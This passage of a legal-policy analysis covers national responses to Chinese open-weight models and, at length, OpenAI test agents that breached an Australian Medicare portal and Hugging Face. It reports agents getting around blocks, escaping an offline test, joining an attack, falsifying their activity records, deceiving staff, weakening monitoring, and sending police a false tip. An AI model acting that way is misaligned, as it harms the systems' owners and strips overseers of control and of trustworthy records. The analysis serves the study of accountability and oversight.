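Apple and Google had grounds to say that it was not. Kamp relied on the GDPR's rules for transfers to other countries. Christakis and Raj point out that under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users in Europe does not make a "transfer". Kamp could reply that DeepSeek also passed the data to other Chinese companies, which may well count as a transfer, but an app store can hardly settle that question from a notice.

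Apple and Google left the app in their German stores, where it was still available in January 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* also questions whether platforms should judge complex privacy disputes, and warns that an app might become "illegal" in one EU country but not in another. Apple and Google have companies in Ireland that EU authorities can reach, so a binding order to them would have been much easier to enforce than one to DeepSeek, though it would not have affected the website or the weights.

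### Acting against hosts and users

A government that cannot reach the developer of an open-weight model can act against the businesses that distribute or run the model, or against its users.

| Target | What an order or ban can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | Take down the file and slow its spread | Existing copies and other sites |
| App store | Stop new installations | Installed apps, the website and the weights |
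| Cloud provider | End large-scale hosted use within the country | Foreign clouds and private machines |
| Public-sector users | Keep the model off official devices and networks | Everyone else |
| Businesses that deploy it | Require safeguards in sensitive services | Criminals and others who hide their use |

Cloud providers are probably the best target for the largest models, but targeting them is less useful when smaller versions fit on a laptop. An authority also needs a legal reason that fits the target. Berlin's complaint about data going to China would not justify removing a file of weights, because the file does not send data anywhere.

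Public-sector bans are the easiest to impose because a government can decide what its own staff use. On 24 January 2025, before the Garante sent its first question, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek. The Pentagon began blocking the service four days later, after some employees had used it for about two days.

Most such bans targeted the app and the website. But in August 2025 the University of Idaho, applying US Department of Energy requirements, also banned downloadable open-weight models from devices the department owned. Christakis and Raj think this matters because a model can itself be flawed even when it sends no data abroad.

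Governments can also impose duties on private users. The Czech cybersecurity agency issued a formal warning about DeepSeek, which legally obliged operators of critical infrastructure to assess the risk and respond. India's technology minister suggested hosting the model on Indian servers after security checks. This would keep data in the country but would not make the model less capable of causing harm.

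### Hosting Chinese models in the United States

By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads. A ban on hosting such models in the United States would therefore disrupt many businesses whose only connection to a Chinese company is using its weights.

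US policymakers have discussed restrictions since Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. In November, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers feared a ban, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to look more closely at companies that host Chinese open-weight models. That scrutiny could put pressure on these companies before any law does.

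A Commerce Department rule issued in mid-November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, so the rule could slow the training of future models. The rule is not aimed at an American cloud company that runs Kimi K3 for American customers.

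Its legal basis is also open to question, because it departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law.

For a hosting ban, Commerce might instead use its power to prohibit technology transactions with companies tied to foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. That power rests largely on the 1977 emergency law, which protects informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and a cloud company could argue that it also covers published weights. Even if the government won, the ban would bind only hosts under American jurisdiction, and a hacker abroad could still run the same weights on a foreign server.

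## OpenAI agents' intrusions at Hugging Face and in Australia

Italy could act against DeepSeek because the company had offered its chatbot to people there. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was not on sale anywhere got into an Australian government website and opened non-public files. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. About three weeks later, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents in both cases and says it did not intend what they did.

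### What happened in June and July

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a portal where researchers can look up statistics. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, recounts that the agent first tried to get non-public data from another health agency. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords. The intrusion happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so accounts give both dates.

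The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability that was supposed to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 1,200 agents got around those barriers, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Some agents also falsified records of their activity. An internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

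OpenAI then searched its past tests and training runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the effects relatively minor and described the agent's contacts with three other government sites as "entirely normal". But documents tabled later show that the agent tried to get non-public data from one of those three sites.

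On 2 October OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government website, according to Lau and colleagues. This was probably the New South Wales case that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, described to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI alerted the state government within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

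### Eighty-three days before the first warning

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
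| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for much of the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to defend, because the company had recorded the incident and the portal was still open to anyone who found the same weakness. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Kwon told the committee that the company had since learned to warn people even when it has only partial information.

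The government was also slow. OpenAI had written to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff took almost 36 hours to see the email and another four days to confirm the problem. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. Any legal response therefore depended on OpenAI reporting itself.

### Applying the computer offences to an AI agent

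Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to data protected by an access control. The Code covers conduct entirely abroad if a result of it occurs in Australia, such as files being opened on an Australian server. A foreign company has a defence if its own country has no equivalent offence, but the United States has one in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors would need the Attorney-General's written consent to charge a foreign company over conduct abroad.

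Prosecutors would then have to prove three things about OpenAI:

1. It caused the access.
2. It intended to cause the access.
3. It knew the access was unauthorised.

They could probably prove the first, that OpenAI caused the access. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and OpenAI built the agent, gave it a task and connected it to the internet.

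Intent is much harder to prove. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. OpenAI's staff wanted spending figures, and nothing published suggests that they expected a break-in. Carelessness would not be enough for this offence, and neither would knowing of a risk and running the test anyway.

Prosecutors might try to treat the agent's apparent purpose as the company's own. Albanese said that the site had blocked the agent and that it had found a way around the blocks, which sounds like deliberate conduct. The Code attributes the acts of an "employee, agent or officer" to a company, but "agent" there almost certainly means a person or company with authority to act for another, not a piece of software.

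Under the Code, a court can also find that a company had the necessary intent if its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI let agents with reduced safeguards onto the open internet when it knew that they sometimes went too far. For the Medicare intrusion, they would need to show what the company knew by mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI describes an incident in May in which OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, but it is unclear when OpenAI recognised what had happened. The argument would be easier to make for an intrusion after August, when the company certainly knew of the problem.

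Even a conviction would cost OpenAI little. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, which converts to a fine of about A$200,000 for a company. OpenAI says it spends the equivalent of about A$717,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour.

Nobody has tested these arguments. In early November, the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid government review asked whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient.

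On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. One asks officials to consider making it a crime for a company to develop a model that engages in harmful conduct if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. Under such a law, a prosecutor would no longer need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. The dispute would instead be about which steps are reasonable when a developer is testing a model whose abilities it does not yet fully know.

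### Privacy law and the duty to notify

A breach of Australia's Privacy Act does not generally depend on intent. The Act applies to conduct abroad by any organisation with an "Australian link", which includes a foreign company that carries on business in Australia. In 2022 the Federal Court's appeal bench found it arguable that Facebook's American parent carried on business there, partly because it placed cookies on Australians' devices. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Australians and has a team in the country, so it would struggle to deny the link.

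However, the Act protects only personal information. If OpenAI is right that its agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, there was no breach of the Act, however wide its reach. Had the agent copied patient records, the Information Commissioner could have investigated OpenAI and asked a court for a penalty of A$50 million or more.

The notification rules would not have helped, because they place the duty to report on the organisation that was breached. An agency or company that holds data must tell the Commissioner and the people affected about a breach likely to cause serious harm, but Services Australia, which held the Medicare portal's data, did not know about the intrusion. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident affecting them within 12 or 72 hours, depending on its severity. Australia has no general law that makes the party behind an intrusion tell the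 victim, so OpenAI's 29-day wait was probably lawful.

Two of the November recommendations address this. The first is that the government should consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. The second is that it should look at legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rule. Under that rule, officials may use what a company volunteers about a cyberattack to help with the response, but generally not to punish the company. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

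### Witnesses and evidence in the United States

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing in Sydney and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A committee of the Australian parliament can summon witnesses and documents, and parliament can punish people who refuse, but the committee cannot enforce a summons against someone in San Francisco. It could have summoned OpenAI's staff in Australia, but they may know little about tests run in the United States.

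Kwon's apology is also of little use to a prosecutor. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 encourages witnesses to speak frankly to parliament by barring courts from relying on the truth of what they say. Investigators would therefore have to prove the same facts with other evidence.

Most of that evidence is in the United States. Police would want the agent's logs, its instructions, and any internal messages about earlier incidents. They could obtain these in three ways:

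- **Voluntary cooperation.** OpenAI offered supporting evidence in its first email. A company that expected charges would probably be more selective.
- **A treaty request.** Australia can ask the US Justice Department to obtain records through an American court. This often takes many months, and the US government can refuse on some grounds.
- **A direct order to an American company.** An agreement in force since January 2024 lets each country's investigators send orders straight to service providers in the other. It is faster, but it covers only offences that carry at least three years in prison, and Australia may not use it to target American citizens or companies. An investigation of OpenAI under section 478.1 would fail on both counts.

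Australia could ask the United States to extradite a person who had the required intent, since a two-year offence is serious enough under their treaty, but it cannot extradite a company. An Australian court could fine OpenAI but, like the European Commission, could probably collect only from assets on its own territory. The US government could prosecute OpenAI, but it too would have to prove intentional access.

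Australia has more leverage over companies that want to build there. The government is encouraging AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give officials more access and influence. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that on 12 October the parliamentary committee advised the prime minister to make early access for security agencies a condition of such training. Australian officials could enforce that condition on their own territory, but it would not apply to a company that continued to train its models in Texas.

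### Whether the EU AI Act required a report

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doubts, for two reasons, that the EU AI Act clearly required OpenAI to do so.

One is the definition of a serious incident. The reporting duty in Article 55 relies on a definition that lawmakers had written for finished AI systems before they added the rules on models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

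- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI thinks harm to property is the only part of the definition that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, but "property" there appears to mean physical objects. The attack damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report it.

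The Commission's guidelines are broader and include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". One of their examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a breach can be reportable when the model is the attacker. A developer could answer that the example concerns the security of its own weights, not an attack on another company. The Code of Practice supports LawAI's reading better, because it requires a report if a model's involvement led, even indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI signed the Code, but neither the Code nor the guidelines bind a court.

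The other reason is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the internal model behind most of the attack was never going to be sold. LawAI's answer is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Sol went on general release on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Since indirect involvement is enough, Sol's part in the attack could bring the whole incident under the Act. OpenAI would then have to describe the internal model too, because a report without it would omit the most relevant information. The argument is sensible, but it works only because a released model happened to be involved.

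As far as is known, the Medicare intrusion had no such connection. The model was unreleased, the victim was outside the EU and the damage was small. LawAI proposes extending the duty to internal models whose behaviour has a substantial effect within the EU, but even that would not cover an intrusion into an Australian portal. European officials would still have good reason to want the information, because the agent could have done the same to a health agency in Portugal.

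OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare intrusion, and it did not report the RubyGems incident, in which some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It wants the AI Office to confirm in its guidelines that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to clarify when near misses do. It also suggests rewarding companies that report incidents, as aviation regulators do by giving people who report them protection from sanctions.

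California's SB 53 has a similar gap, apart from its deadlines. Under LawAI's reading, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape control also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that falsified their records might meet that test, though a developer could easily convince itself that they don't. LawAI recommends that California make every autonomous cyberattack reportable, even if it causes no harm.

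### The FTC investigation and Congress

American authorities have fewer jurisdictional problems, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating in the summer and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each is more than 50 pages long and demands records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

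Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own on 9 October. Lau and colleagues list several: Anthropic's agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee for voter data on a Georgia state website. The company told the Australian committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusion into an Australian government site.

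If a company ignores a subpoena, the FTC can ask a federal judge to enforce it. That gives the agency far better access to internal records than Australian investigators have. How the FTC could use those records is less clear. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, so the FTC could compare what OpenAI said about safety with what its staff knew. The test for an unfair practice is whether it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

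The FTC's authority over unfair practices is an awkward fit for this case. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel chain whose weak security had exposed its own customers' payment details to hackers. The direct victims of OpenAI's agents, however, were another company and a foreign government, and OpenAI's customers are not known to have lost anything. The FTC would have a better case if the attack had put Hugging Face's users at risk.

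FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test results in a hack. That would apply to the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, but it might not cover the Medicare agent, whose task was to look up statistics.

The Medicare case's location does not necessarily prevent the FTC from considering it. Since 2006, the FTC's powers have covered injuries abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. The FTC can also gather evidence for a foreign agency investigating conduct similar to a consumer-protection violation, which could be more useful to an Australian regulator than to the police.

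The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it normally issues an order, often agreed in a settlement, that imposes security duties for many years. The company faces penalties if it breaks the order. There is no sign so far of any finding or penalty in this investigation.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, Axios reported. A Senate committee can subpoena people and records anywhere in the United States, so Altman could not avoid a subpoena by staying in the country. The committee can expose what happened and propose laws, but it cannot fine OpenAI or order the company to change its tests.

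### Rules for training and testing

Neither case involved a release, so rules about release did not apply. Nobody had offered the Medicare agent's model to the public, and OpenAI says it never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A Chinese filing, a report under SB 53 or a 30-day government review would have come after the intrusions, if at all. Like those rules, OpenAI's later decisions to restrict GPT-6 Astra and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned what customers would receive.

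The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing, and testers often have to lower a model's safeguards to learn what it can do. Regulators therefore cannot solve this problem by discouraging tests, so the rules need to cover how developers contain a model while they test it.

On 16 October CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published ten practices concerning incidents during the training or testing of advanced agents. The agencies urge developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks, and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach.

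Both pieces of advice match known failures. The Hugging Face agents escaped from a test that should have been offline. The second concern gained support four days later, when OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken its monitoring. Limits on network access are harder to apply in a case like Medicare, where the agent needs the internet to find spending figures. A developer can still restrict which sites the agent visits and what it may do there, though this makes the test less realistic.

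The practices are voluntary, but the FTC might cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Other governments are considering compulsory rules.

| Source | Legal force | What it covers during training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| US practices of 16 October | Voluntary | Containing agents, monitoring them and managing incidents |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act binds; the Code is voluntary | Testing and incident reports, with doubts about unreleased models |
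| Australia's planned AI standards | None yet; legislation due in 2027 | Security controls at every stage, rapid incident reports and independent evaluation |
| UK parliamentary committee's proposal | None | Power to pause high-risk training and testing |

The British proposal comes from the committee chaired by Liam Byrne. The committee's report treats weak controls on training, testing and internal use as a separate gap from weak controls on deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a new regulator with power over all of these activities.

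Australia's plans are further advanced. The government announced on 10 November that a new regulator would enforce the standards with significant penalties, and that the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess models. The review's findings remain unpublished, and Albanese suggested this was because of national security. The parliamentary committee has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. For companies that train models abroad, it suggests relying on the international network of AI safety institutes. The firm notes that none of this changes current law.

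An Australian law could make OpenAI accept evaluators as a condition of doing business in the country, but could not put them inside a building in San Francisco without the company's consent. The US government could also use export controls to cut off Australian evaluators, as its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did to UK AISI. A duty to report incidents would be easier to carry out because the company could report by email. On 10 November a reporter asked Albanese whether the June intrusion would have breached his proposed laws, and he did not answer directly.
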